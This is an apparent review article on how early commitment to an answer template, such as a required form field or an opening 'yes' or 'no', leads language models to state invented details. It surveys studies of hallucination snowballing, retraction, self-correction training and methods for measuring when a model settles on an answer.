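# Early commitment to an answer template as a cause of invented details in language models

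## What it means to commit to an answer template

Language models sometimes state specific details for which they have no basis. One suspected cause is early commitment to an answer template. A form, a user's request or the model's own opening words can require a particular kind of detail before the model has one to give. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a support ticket for an untranscribed phone call and asked about the customer's mood. The model replied in prose that there was no evidence of it, but wrote "frustrated" when it had to fill in a form with a required sentiment field.

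The model had the same ticket both times. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that explanations of invented content usually start with what a model doesn't know. The model did lack information here, but it lacked the same information when it answered honestly. The format made the difference, and it could have done so in more than one way. Distinguishing these requires some understanding of how a model writes.

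### Writing one token at a time

A language model assigns probabilities to what may come next in a text. Its unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt x, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Decoding software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y is therefore a product with one factor for each token:

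P(y | x) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the procedure with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a very likely first token, and once it is in the text, "Darwin" becomes the most probable continuation. If the software had drawn a different first name, the model would have computed which surnames fit that name instead. The formula treats everything to the right of the bar as given, including both the user's words and the model's own earlier words, and nothing in it marks y₁ as a guess.

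Training also encourages this commitment. During pretraining, the model always predicts the next token from the real preceding text, never from its own predictions, which Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. Zhang, Press and colleagues suspect that a model that opens with a wrong answer goes on to write false support for it because this training teaches it to stay consistent with whatever is already in the context.

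There is some statistical evidence that invented claims come in runs. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares how often a claim is unsupported after an unsupported claim with how often it is unsupported after a supported one. The ratio rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85. Part of that reflects topics the model knew nothing about, where every claim is likely to be unsupported. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the ratio was lower but still above 1, ranging from 1.08 to 1.71. Even this is only a correlation, because a difficult part of a familiar topic would also produce a run of unsupported claims, whatever the model had just written.

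Ordinary decoding cannot go back and erase. Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, work out the consequence for two neighbouring tokens. Write π for the true probabilities and ε for the model's small errors. The error in the pair is then approximately

ε(x₁, x₂) ≈ ε(x₁) π(x₂ | x₁) + ε(x₂ | x₁) π(x₁)

Even if the error in the second prediction is zero, the first term remains, because perfectly predicting what follows a bad token doesn't correct that token. The proposed remedy is to let the model redraw tokens within a short window of recent text, which brought relative gains of 5 to 10% on reasoning and coding tests.

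An ordinary model cannot delete what it has written, but it can still write "no, that is wrong" and carry on. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes such correction in mid-answer as routine, yet models often fail to do it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the errors come from someone else, and found that they failed 64.5% of the time on average. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut that rate by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which recounts the result for fourteen open models. So the models mostly had the ability to correct these errors, but the text they had already written did not trigger it.

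Giving a model the ability to delete text would not be enough to make it correct invented details. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) describes a small experimental model that writes by moving a cursor and can delete. When it has just repeated a token by mistake, it deletes the repeat with a probability of 0.85 to 0.87, but it rarely catches a wrong token that looks plausible. Diffusion language models start from a masked text and fill it in over several passes, and in principle they can also return to an earlier token (*Can You Detect the Difference?*, 2025). Yet *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that the usual masked versions do not reliably do so, because their training gives them no signal for telling right visible tokens from wrong ones. This matters for fabrication in particular because invented details are nearly always plausible.

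### Template, slot, fabrication, opt-out, revision

A *template* is the expected shape of an answer, such as a form, a reference list, a proof, or the outline of a report. A *slot* is a place in a template that needs specific content, such as the sentiment field in the support form, the seventh entry in a list of ten references, or the lemma on which a proof depends. A template can be as small as one slot with two possible values. For example, Jurafsky and Martin give a prompt for classifying a review as positive or negative that lists the choices P and N and ends on an open parenthesis, so one of the two letters is almost certain to follow. Neither letter fits a review that expresses no opinion.

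A *fabrication* is a specific detail that a model states as fact without any basis. Supplying a date for an undated invoice is fabrication, whereas copying the wrong date from a dated one is an ordinary error. A fabricated detail can also happen to be true. The customer on the untranscribed call, for example, may well have been frustrated. General accuracy figures therefore don't directly measure fabrication. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that 17 to 31% of the values in filled-in forms were wrong, even for models whose forms had the correct structure more than 97% of the time. This is good evidence that correct structure doesn't ensure correct values, but the wrong values include misread ones as well as invented ones.

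An *opt-out* is a permitted answer indicating that the information is missing, such as "insufficient evidence", "retrieval failed", or an empty value. A required field can still have one. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers whose software needs replies in a fixed format, says that every field in a schema (a machine-readable description of the fields and the values each may take) must be required. It also shows how to let a field accept "null", meaning no value, so that the field must appear but may be empty. The person who writes the schema therefore decides whether a field has an opt-out. The guide also warns that the model will always try to fit the schema, which can lead to hallucinations when the input is unrelated to it.

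*Revision* means changing or withdrawing something already written or decided. It differs from an opt-out, which lets the model avoid filling a slot, and a template may allow one without the other. An essay allows both. A form whose sentiment field accepts "null" has an opt-out, but once the model has entered "frustrated" in that field, it can only continue with the rest of the form, and it cannot retract the answer unless a later field takes free text.

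### Where the commitment comes from

*Commitment* is the point after which a model's output follows an answer or shape already chosen. It can arise in three places, which call for different experiments and, presumably, different remedies.

Commitment may come from outside. A developer supplies a schema, or a user writes "give ten references", and the template is part of the prompt x before the model has produced anything. Some software goes further and enforces the schema by blocking every token that would break it, which is known as constrained decoding. Suppose that a model, left to itself, would answer the question about the customer's mood with "unknown" 90% of the time, "frustrated" 6% and "calm" 4%, and suppose for simplicity that each of these is one token. If the schema allows only the last two, the software removes "unknown" and rescales the rest, and "frustrated" comes out 60% of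 the time. The finished form carries no trace of the 90%. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is how such blocking works.)

A model can also commit itself in its first words. Zhang, Press and colleagues found that chatbots answer a yes/no question with "yes" or "no" and then explain, even when the question needs several steps of working. If the answer begins with "Yes", that word is y₁, and every later factor in the product is conditional on it. Nobody imposed this commitment on the model, which could have begun with the working instead.

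Finally, the model may settle on something internally before any of it appears in the text. This is harder to define. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define it for yes/no tasks in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*. At each position before the verdict, they compare the probabilities the model gives to continuing with "yes" and with "no". The model has committed at the earliest position where its eventual answer leads by a set margin and stays ahead from then on. This definition can be applied only after the model has answered, and it concerns the answer the model gives, whether right or wrong.

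Other researchers ask for a causal demonstration. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans a word only if some internal representation causes it to write both that word later and a context that fits it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the larger models write "an" because they are planning to write "accountant". Suppressing the features that represented the planned word made the models less likely to choose "an". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a longer-range case from earlier work. A model completing a rhyme wrote a line ending in "rabbit", but when experimenters suppressed its internal representation of "rabbit", it wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

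Showing that a model has committed to an answer requires causal evidence. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) shows that an answer readable from a model's internal state may only be the next name the model is about to mention, on its way to a different conclusion. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could often read a model's final answer from its internal state before it had written any reasoning, and they could also change the answer by altering that state. These studies deal with a single word or a choice between a few answers, and Hanna and Ameisen found that even large Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead when completing couplets. None of this work establishes that a model commits internally to the outline of a whole report or to a list of ten items.

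The three can also occur together. In OpenAI's system, the model writes the fields in the order the schema lists them. If the developer puts "verdict" above "explanation", an outside template makes the model begin its own answer with the verdict, and the explanation has to follow it.

### The question and four explanations

Suppose a template has a slot that the model cannot properly fill from what it has been told, has retrieved or has worked out. The question is whether fixing the template, or the answer, early causes the model to invent content that it would not have invented if it had committed later or not at all. An invented detail has at least four possible explanations.

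- **Early commitment:** the slot or the answer was fixed before the material was there, and the model wrote whatever would be consistent with it.
- **No opt-out:** the template contained no permitted way to say that the information was missing.
- **Reward for full answers:** training and grading favour a guess over an admission of uncertainty, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue, and human raters often prefer a confident reply to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds.
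- **Unnoticed gap:** the model did not know the fact, or did not notice that it was missing.

These are not mutually exclusive, and an ordinary example of fabrication is usually compatible with all four. Evidence would come from a comparison that keeps the input and the question the same and changes only the template, its timing or its opt-out. Usman follows this plan by asking one question about one document first in prose and then in a form. But moving from prose to a required form both imposes a shape and removes the opportunity to say "there is no evidence". Separating these two effects requires a second form, identical except that each field accepts an opt-out. A control in which the information is present is also needed, because a model that opts out of everything would otherwise look honest.

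The effect of timing is harder to test. An experimenter can keep the same fields but move the verdict below the explanation, or withhold the format until the model has read the material. If the model then invents fewer details, early commitment looks like a cause. But a model that writes its explanation first also has more steps to work out the answer, so the extra computation may explain some of the improvement. A good experiment would give the model the same amount of computation in both orders.

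To test for an unnoticed gap, one can ask the same model in a fresh conversation whether the invented claim is true. A wrong answer on its own does not prove ignorance, since *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) finds many cases in which the model gave substantial probability to the correct answer and still produced a wrong one. The effect of reward is the hardest to isolate from outside, because changing the prompt does not change how a model was trained. Isolating it requires comparing models with different training, ideally two versions of one model that differ in nothing else. If a model lists ten references and three are invented, this shows that it filled the slots, but without a matched request for "as many as you can verify", it does not rule out any of the four explanations.

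## Saying yes or no before working out the answer

The best-known experiment on early commitment dates from spring 2023 and used two OpenAI chatbots that have since been replaced. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions that take several steps to work out, without specifying a format for the answer. ChatGPT opened with "Yes" or "No" 98.40% of the time and GPT-4 95.67%. Most of these answers were wrong, and the models went on to support them with false claims. When the researchers quoted the claims back in a new conversation, the same models usually rejected them. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern *hallucination snowballing*.

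One question was whether 9677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is actually 9685, and the error is easy to spot because every multiple of 745 ends in 5 or 0. Asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. The opening "No" in the first answer had created a template to fill in. The natural way to show that a number is not prime is to write it as a product of two smaller whole numbers, and no such pair exists for 9677.

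### Three sets of questions

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, and all the questions in a set had the same correct answer. The first set asked whether a number was prime, and the answer was always yes because every number was a prime drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000. The second set asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The researchers removed every pairing for which such a senator existed, so the answer was always no. Each question in the third set listed twelve one-way flights among cities labeled with letters and asked whether one could fly from one named city to another, and the answer was again always no.

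The answer was fixed so that a model getting such a question wrong would have to produce a factorisation, a senator or a flight that an experimenter could check.

| Questions | Correct answer | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | Yes | 339 | 125 (37%) | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| Senators | No | 153 | 98 (64%) | 435 | 323 (74%) |
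| Flights | No | 410 | 396 (97%) | 442 | 417 (94%) |

Accuracy averaged 39.87% for ChatGPT and only 16.6% for GPT-4, supposedly the stronger model. On average ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 87%. (The paper prints 68.6% for ChatGPT on the senators, but 98 out of 153 is 64%, which would bring its average down to about 66%.)

### Why one word is too early

Zhang and colleagues expect snowballing under two conditions. The first is *initial committal*, in which the model states its answer before the explanation, as people often do with yes/no questions. The second is that the problem is *inherently sequential*, meaning that later steps of the solution depend on the results of earlier ones.

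The second condition matters because a transformer, the usual design of language models, produces each token by passing the input once through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. The model can do a longer calculation only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back as it produces later tokens, and it has no such results to use if its first token is the verdict.

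Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer of limited numerical precision, in a single generation step, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. TC⁰ does not include finding out whether a network contains a route from one point to another, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. It very probably does not include testing whether a number is prime either.

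The theorem offers less support than it seems to, though. It concerns what happens as inputs grow, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it applies only above a certain size. There are only about 2,100 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, few enough for a large model to memorise. The flight questions all reuse one small network with the letters changed. The senator questions fall outside the theorem's two examples, since the difficulty is in going through a state's senators and recalling where each one studied. So the theorem makes it plausible that a one-word answer will often be a guess, but it doesn't prove that these questions couldn't be answered in a single step.

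Nor does it explain why the guesses were so bad. Tossing a coin would have given 50%.

### What a single correct answer hides

The low scores probably reflect default answers. In the same year, people disputed whether GPT-4 had deteriorated after its score on 500 primes fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* added 500 composite numbers to the test and found that the March version called nearly every number prime, while the June version called nearly every number composite. *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, is more favorable to GPT-4. It puts accuracy on primes and composites together at 84% in March and 51% in June, and attributes part of the drop to the model following step-by-step instructions less readily. On either account,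 a test in which every question has the same correct answer mostly measures which answer a model gives by default.

GPT-4's 16.6% is therefore not an estimate of its accuracy on yes/no questions in general. This barely weakens the argument about snowballing, which concerns what a model writes after giving a wrong answer, whatever caused the error.

A more serious problem with the recognition figures is that the experimenters asked the models only about false claims. The correct reply was always "no", so a model that said "no" to everything would have scored 100%. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how often the models accepted true claims of the same kind. Even a model that cannot divide could do well by guessing "no", which is a sensible guess because only one number in thirteen is a multiple of 13.

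The primes are the worst case because "No" is both the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to the follow-up. Zhang and colleagues reran the test in March 2024 for a second version of the paper, published that year. This time GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, got 94.6% of the primes wrong and rejected 99.4% of its false factorisations, up from 37% a year earlier. It may have become better at division, but a model that had simply come to answer "No" to questions about numbers would produce the same two figures. The same doubt applies to the 9677 example.

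A general habit of saying "no" cannot explain all of these results. In 2023 ChatGPT accepted most of its own false factorisations. In one of the senator examples, GPT-4 confirmed that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire, which is true, before denying that he had studied at the University of Pennsylvania. The flights are the best evidence, because the wrong answer to the original question is "Yes" and the right answer to the follow-up is "No", so a default to either word cannot explain both. The list of flights was also in the prompt both times, so the model did not lack the information. GPT-4 rejected 94% of the flights it had invented. A control with real flights would have been easy to run, and it would have shown how much of that figure reflects recognition rather than a habit of saying "no".

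Even a perfect recognition test would not show what caused the false claims. Zhang and colleagues never changed the first word alone, for example by making GPT-4 begin with "Yes" when asked about a prime number and checking whether the invented factors disappeared. They infer the first word's influence from the order of the text and from the models' later self-contradictions.

Their explanation is that models learn to stay consistent with what is already on the page. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, propose something simpler. They measure how strongly a sequence of words s in the input is associated with an output o:

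Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o | s) / P(o) ]

A positive value means that s makes o more likely. In Sun and colleagues' example, mentioning *The Lion King* makes a model more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film, even when the question describes a different singer. A false premise would likewise strengthen the association with a false continuation. They offer this as an intuition about snowballing and do not test it. In both accounts the opening words help cause the invented detail, but only the first includes a learned tendency towards consistency.

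### Attempts to prevent snowballing

The obvious remedy is to have the model work out the answer before saying yes or no. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, ChatGPT's average error rate fell from 60.13% to 9.40% and GPT-4's from 83.40% to 3.87%. Neither model made any mistakes on the questions about senators. Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation rather than from answering yes or no later.

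With the instruction, GPT-4 gave 58 wrong answers, and in 55 of them (about 95%) it made false claims that it rejected when asked about them separately. Without the instruction, it did this in 1,086 of 1,251 wrong answers (about 87%). Although the share rose, the instruction prevented most snowballing because it prevented most wrong answers.

Some of the remaining errors show that a model can also commit to something other than a yes-or-no answer, such as a count. While working through one of the flight questions, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of city E when there were only two. It then listed three, filling the third place with a flight to city C that did not exist, and chose that flight in the next step.

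The 2024 version of the paper reports weaker results for the step-by-step instruction. On LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, the instruction barely changed the average error rate, which was 66.67% without it and 66.87% with it. Zhang and colleagues also combined three problems in one question, such as "Are any of the following numbers not prime: 2171, 2843, 1289?" (They say they built these questions from primes, but 2171 is 13 × 167.) Even with the instruction, GPT-3.5 got 60% of the combined questions wrong and GPT-4 got 57% wrong.

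With the same instruction, GPT-4 failed on 7.4% of single primes and 70% of the combined questions. Having three problems in each question explains only part of this increase. If GPT-4's errors were independent and it needed all three numbers right, it would have failed on about 21% of the combined questions (1 − 0.926³). Zhang and colleagues read the outputs and report that the models were again committing to answers too early.

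Changing how the software picks tokens did not help either. Raising the temperature, a setting that gives less likely tokens a better chance, left GPT-4's error rate between 81% and 84%. Beam search seemed more promising because it keeps several candidate texts going and compares their overall probability, so it might later drop a text that began with a bad first word. The first version of the paper includes no test of beam search because OpenAI's interface did not support it. The 2024 version reports a test on LLaMA-2-70B-chat with ten candidates. Errors fell from 50% to 35% on the primes but rose from 53% to 73% on the senators, and the average did not change.

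Zhang and colleagues suggested that training texts rarely contain retractions because their writers have already removed the mistakes. They proposed training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by a phrase such as "Sorry, that was incorrect" and then by the right solution, but they did not test this.

### Models that take an answer back

In a later paper, *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) began by measuring how often models retract an answer without being prompted. They asked three small open models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. If a model said "Hillary Clinton", who was born in Chicago, they let it continue writing to see whether it would withdraw the answer.

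This experiment avoids both weaknesses of the earlier recognition test. Yang and Jia checked the models' knowledge with open questions, such as where Hillary Clinton was born, which a model cannot answer by habitually saying "no". They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to these questions contradicted it. They also included correct answers, so that a model could not score well by retracting everything.

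The models rarely retracted their answers. Llama 3.1 8B did best, retracting 26% of its wrong answers to such questions. On a harder set, which asked for a child of a named parent, Llama retracted 15% of its wrong answers, Qwen2.5 7B 3% and Olmo2 7B 1.5%. The answers that the models did retract were usually wrong, with a precision between 77% and 99%.

One reason was that Llama ended the sentence or the whole answer immediately after the name in 74% of the cases in the first set. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to go on, it withdrew 57% of its wrong answers instead of 26%. Adding "is" had no effect on the parent questions.

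To find out why models fail to retract wrong answers, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones on unrelated questions. They call its output the model's momentary belief. The probe was poor at predicting whether a model's own answer was correct, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. Shifting the internal state towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, including correct ones, while shifting it towards "correct" almost eliminated retraction.

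In Yang and Jia's experiments, the models' internal state just after a wrong answer mostly resembled the state after a correct one. The models had the relevant facts stored, since they could supply them when asked, but did not apply them to what they had just written. This makes snowballing look more like a failure to notice an error than a case of registering an answer as false and defending it for the sake of consistency.

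Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama on examples that followed each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". The share of wrong answers it withdrew rose considerably, to 85% on the first set and 90% on the parent questions. Precision on the first set fell from 90% to 78%, so the model also withdrew more correct answers. The training and test questions were of the same kind and all called for a single name, so it is unclear how far the effect of the training would extend to an essay or a list.

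### Training on mistakes and corrections

*Self-Correction Bench*, the experiment in which models missed errors in their own text but corrected the same errors in a user's, supports the idea that training texts contain too few corrections. It counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in fine-tuning data. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none. In two datasets generated by reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, the medians were 30 and 170.

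Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on only 5,306 examples of such reasoning closed 76% of the gap between correcting users' errors and correcting its own. The improvement appeared on math problems, although nearly all the examples were about other subjects. The model seems to have learned a general habit of checking rather than new facts.

In these tests, the experimenter planted the errors. When *Self-Correction Bench* instead showed models their own errors, presented as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Zhang and colleagues' figures of 67% and 87% come from questions chosen to make false claims easy to check. With more ordinary errors, models may recognize their mistakes much less often, in which case a habit of rechecking their answers will not be enough.

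Others have trained models to backtrack explicitly, much as Zhang and colleagues proposed. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reviews the early attempts. One put wrong steps directly before their corrections in the training data, which improved simple reasoning, but only in tiny models of 124 million parameters. Another taught models of 2 and 8 billion parameters to back out of unsafe answers. Its effects were weak after ordinary fine-tuning and much stronger after reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and is rewarded for the good ones.

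The design of the training examples matters because a model trained on wrong steps might learn to make them. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) mixes ordinary correct solutions with examples that begin correctly, take one wrong step and end on a special backtrack token. Part of the training objective specifically rewards the model for producing that token after a wrong step. *LogicTrack* (2026) uses the model's own errors, whereas earlier work mostly planted errors or sampled them in mathematics. A formal logic solver checks the model's reasoning step by step, and each of the about 6,000 training examples contains the correct steps so far, the step that failed, a backtrack token and a verified continuation. Both methods rely on steps that someone can verify, and a logic solver cannot check whether a biographical detail is invented.

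### Snowballing in reasoning models

Reasoning models have had much of the training that Zhang and colleagues asked for, and they are better at correcting themselves. In *Self-Correction Bench*, they corrected errors planted in their own text about as often as errors in a user's text. Qwen3-32B can run with or without written reasoning. Given a planted error in its own text, it reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without reasoning and 89.4% with it.

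Their reasoning may still snowball. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the original experiment in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*. They gave 2,500 problems to two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of them a reasoning model. When a final answer was wrong, a much larger model located the faulty step and decided whether it was a factual error. If it was, the larger model wrote a separate question about the fact, which the researchers put to the small model without the surrounding reasoning. In nearly 70% of the cases with hallucinations, the small model now got the fact right. They conclude that the surrounding text had misled it.

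The conclusion may be right, and Hu and colleagues report further experiments with added context that agree with it, but the figure alone does not establish it. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of fact right 70% of the time, whatever the context. If an experimenter collects its errors and asks again, it will get about 70% of them right. An experimenter could check for this by also asking again about the steps the model got right and counting how many it now gets wrong. Removing the reasoning also removes the rest of the text along with any early commitment, so the original errors could have come from the commitment or just from a long and distracting text.

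They also tried to remedy this during reinforcement learning by sampling several solutions to each problem and giving more weight to steps that agreed with the other solutions, particularly the correct ones. An error caused by one line of reasoning should be missing from the others. This method beat the baseline by a modest 1.8% on average across tests of mathematics and hallucination.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* provides stronger causal evidence. It found that unsupported claims tend to follow one another in long answers, and it also reports an intervention. While a model was writing, a stronger model scored the candidates for each next token. Where the two models' scores diverged sharply, the software made the tokens with the most unusual disagreement less likely. Across six models from three families, this removed 35 to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. Applying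 it only to the words between an unsupported claim and the next claim still prevented 21 to 60% of the unsupported claims that would have followed. What a model writes after one invention evidently affects whether it produces another. But some of the benefit could come from the stronger model's knowledge, because its scores determine which tokens become less likely.

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to commit to a mistake, but also to correct one. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey of errors in reasoning models, therefore treats the accumulation of errors as a hypothesis and says that a test must count corrections as well as new claims. Zhang and colleagues counted only wrong answers and the support given for them, so they would have counted an answer that the model corrected in time as a success, without recording the correction.

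Writing the reasoning first also does not guarantee that the answer depends on it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gave models pairs of yes/no questions that differ only in the order of the two things compared, so that giving the same answer to both is a contradiction. The models sometimes answered "No" to both and changed their arguments to fit, even altering facts between versions. The paper argues that this pattern is too systematic to be explained by the wording of a question affecting which facts a model recalls. In such cases, the model may have settled on its answer before writing the argument, even though the answer appears last.

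## When a model settles on its answer

To find out when a model settles on an answer, researchers cut its reasoning off at some point, make it answer immediately, and compare that answer with the one it gives when it can finish. Repeating this at many points shows where the answer stops changing.

### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Qwen3-14B from Alibaba and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 from Google) on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's answer and the probability of the answer's first token.

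Write pᵢ for that probability after sentence i. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence that raises it most:

i* = argmaxᵢ (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

In 3,119 solutions by gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. One sentence usually took the model from no clear answer to almost its full final confidence. The definition does not guarantee such a sharp transition, since every series of numbers has a largest rise.

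The boundary's position depended mostly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b took 43 to 68%, depending on the task. The reasoning before the boundary affected the answer. On mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b often favored a different answer for a while, with an average probability of 0.69, before dropping it. After the boundary the answer hardly changed, although the models kept writing "wait" and "but" about as often as before.

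Scalena and colleagues call the later text *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this, they changed some of the numbers by up to five in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, but in only 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and made the model answer at the boundary.

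With half the numbers changed, the figures were 72% and 27%. "Epiphenomenal" is too strong a word, since damage to the later text altered more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison is also uneven, because a model with damaged later text could still rely on the intact earlier text, while a model with damaged earlier text had nothing else to read.

Scalena and colleagues left out problems that a model could solve without reasoning, where it might settle soonest. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that when a model settles depends on the difficulty of the question. They trained probes to read the final answer from the internal states of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and used them to stop the reasoning early. Accuracy stayed similar, and token use fell by up to 80% on MMLU, a broad test with many easy recall questions, but by at most 30% on graduate-level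 science.

By contrast, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models writing out arithmetic step by step settled on the correct result only near the end of the working. They could sometimes give it much earlier, but then gave a wrong answer when the working was cut off at a later point, so a single correct answer partway through does not prove that the model has settled.

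### Weighing "yes" against "no"

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied snowballing) do not make the model write an answer early. Their measure of its preference at each token is the difference between the log-probabilities of a "yes" and a "no" verdict:

δ = S(yes) − S(no) = log [ P(yes) / P(no) ]

A positive δ favors "yes" and a negative one "no". They count a model as committed when δ is at least 2 away from zero, which gives the leading answer at least 88.1% of the probability that the two share.

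Their main task has Qwen3-4B, a small model, fill in a five-line template to decide whether the sum of four numbers is even. Take 12, 7, 5 and 9. (The template is theirs, but the numbers and probabilities here are invented.)

| Line just written | P(yes) | P(no) | δ | Share of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 = 12 + 7 = 19 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.69 | 33% |
| s2 = 5 + 9 = 14 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | −1.10 | 75% |
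| total = 19 + 14 = 33 | 0.001 | 0.02 | −3.00 | 95% |
| parity = odd | 0.0001 | 0.9 | −9.10 | over 99.9% |

The fifth line will be "Verdict: no". After the third line, δ is below −2 and stays there, so the model has committed by then. The *lead* is the number of tokens between the point of commitment and the verdict.

In three versions of this task, the verdict came after 41 to 54 tokens, and the lead averaged 17 to 20. When the question was whether a + b is greater than c + d, the verdict came after 37 tokens, and the lead was 31. The longer lead makes sense because one can often see at a glance which pair is larger, whereas a sum's parity depends on every number in it.

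The lead also depends on the layout. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with more tightly controlled templates, the lead shrank to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens for parity and 13.7 for the comparison. Since "Verdict:" takes up a few tokens, the model in the parity task had probably settled only as it wrote "odd" or "even", which is the appropriate time to settle. The researchers varied the template, but the prompt always contained the numbers the model needed, so it had no missing detail to invent.

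A high δ at one moment does not reliably predict the final answer. In the original parity tasks, δ changed sign between two and seven times on average before the verdict. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that treated the model as committed once δ had passed the threshold and kept its sign for three tokens. This rule predicted the model's answer 51 to 52% of the time on parity, no better than chance, and 95% of the time on the comparison. Rules that they tuned on some examples and tested on others were right 90 to 100% of the time.

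They also haven't shown that δ controls the answer. When they altered the model's internal state to push δ in either direction, δ moved by at most about 0.12 on average, and none of the final answers changed.

The measure is also limited for studying invented details because it ignores every continuation except the two verdicts. In the first row of the table, the verdicts have a combined probability of 0.06% because the model is about to write the next line. That probability would be just as low if the model were about to write "there is not enough information". The calculation would discard that possibility and show a lean towards "yes", just as constrained decoding discards "unknown" and rescales the rest.

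Forcing an answer has a similar weakness. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the words they add may push a model to commit when it would otherwise have kept reasoning. Both methods can show when a model settles on one answer over others, but not whether it would have opted out if given the option.

### The few tokens that decide an answer

Most tokens in an answer decide very little. One way to find those that matter is to compute the entropy of the model's prediction at each step:

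H = −∑ᵥ P(v) log P(v)

Here v runs over the vocabulary. H is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* plots H for an answer by Qwen3.5-9B. It is close to zero nearly everywhere, with a few sharp peaks. At an early peak the model settled on Britain as the subject, and at a later one it chose the name "Nicola". The preceding text almost completely determined the words between those two choices.

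Entropy is only a rough guide to where the answer begins. In 500 full-sentence answers, the highest entropy peak coincided with the start of the answer only 20% of the time. Short trivia questions avoid this problem because instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow users' requests) answer them immediately, so the choice of answer happens at the first token.

The paper gave each model 3,000 such questions and added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted name for the correct answer. When the answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, for example, "Saint" had a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, for a total of 0.49. But the software picks the single most likely token, which was "Mos", as in Moscow, at 0.312.

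A *commitment failure* is a wrong answer given although the correct one had a total of at least 0.2. These made up 16 to 47% of the wrong answers from nine instruction-tuned models, and the share rose with size in both families:

| Instruction-tuned model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | First token already wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (2.9%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 (6.0%) |
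| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6.0%) |
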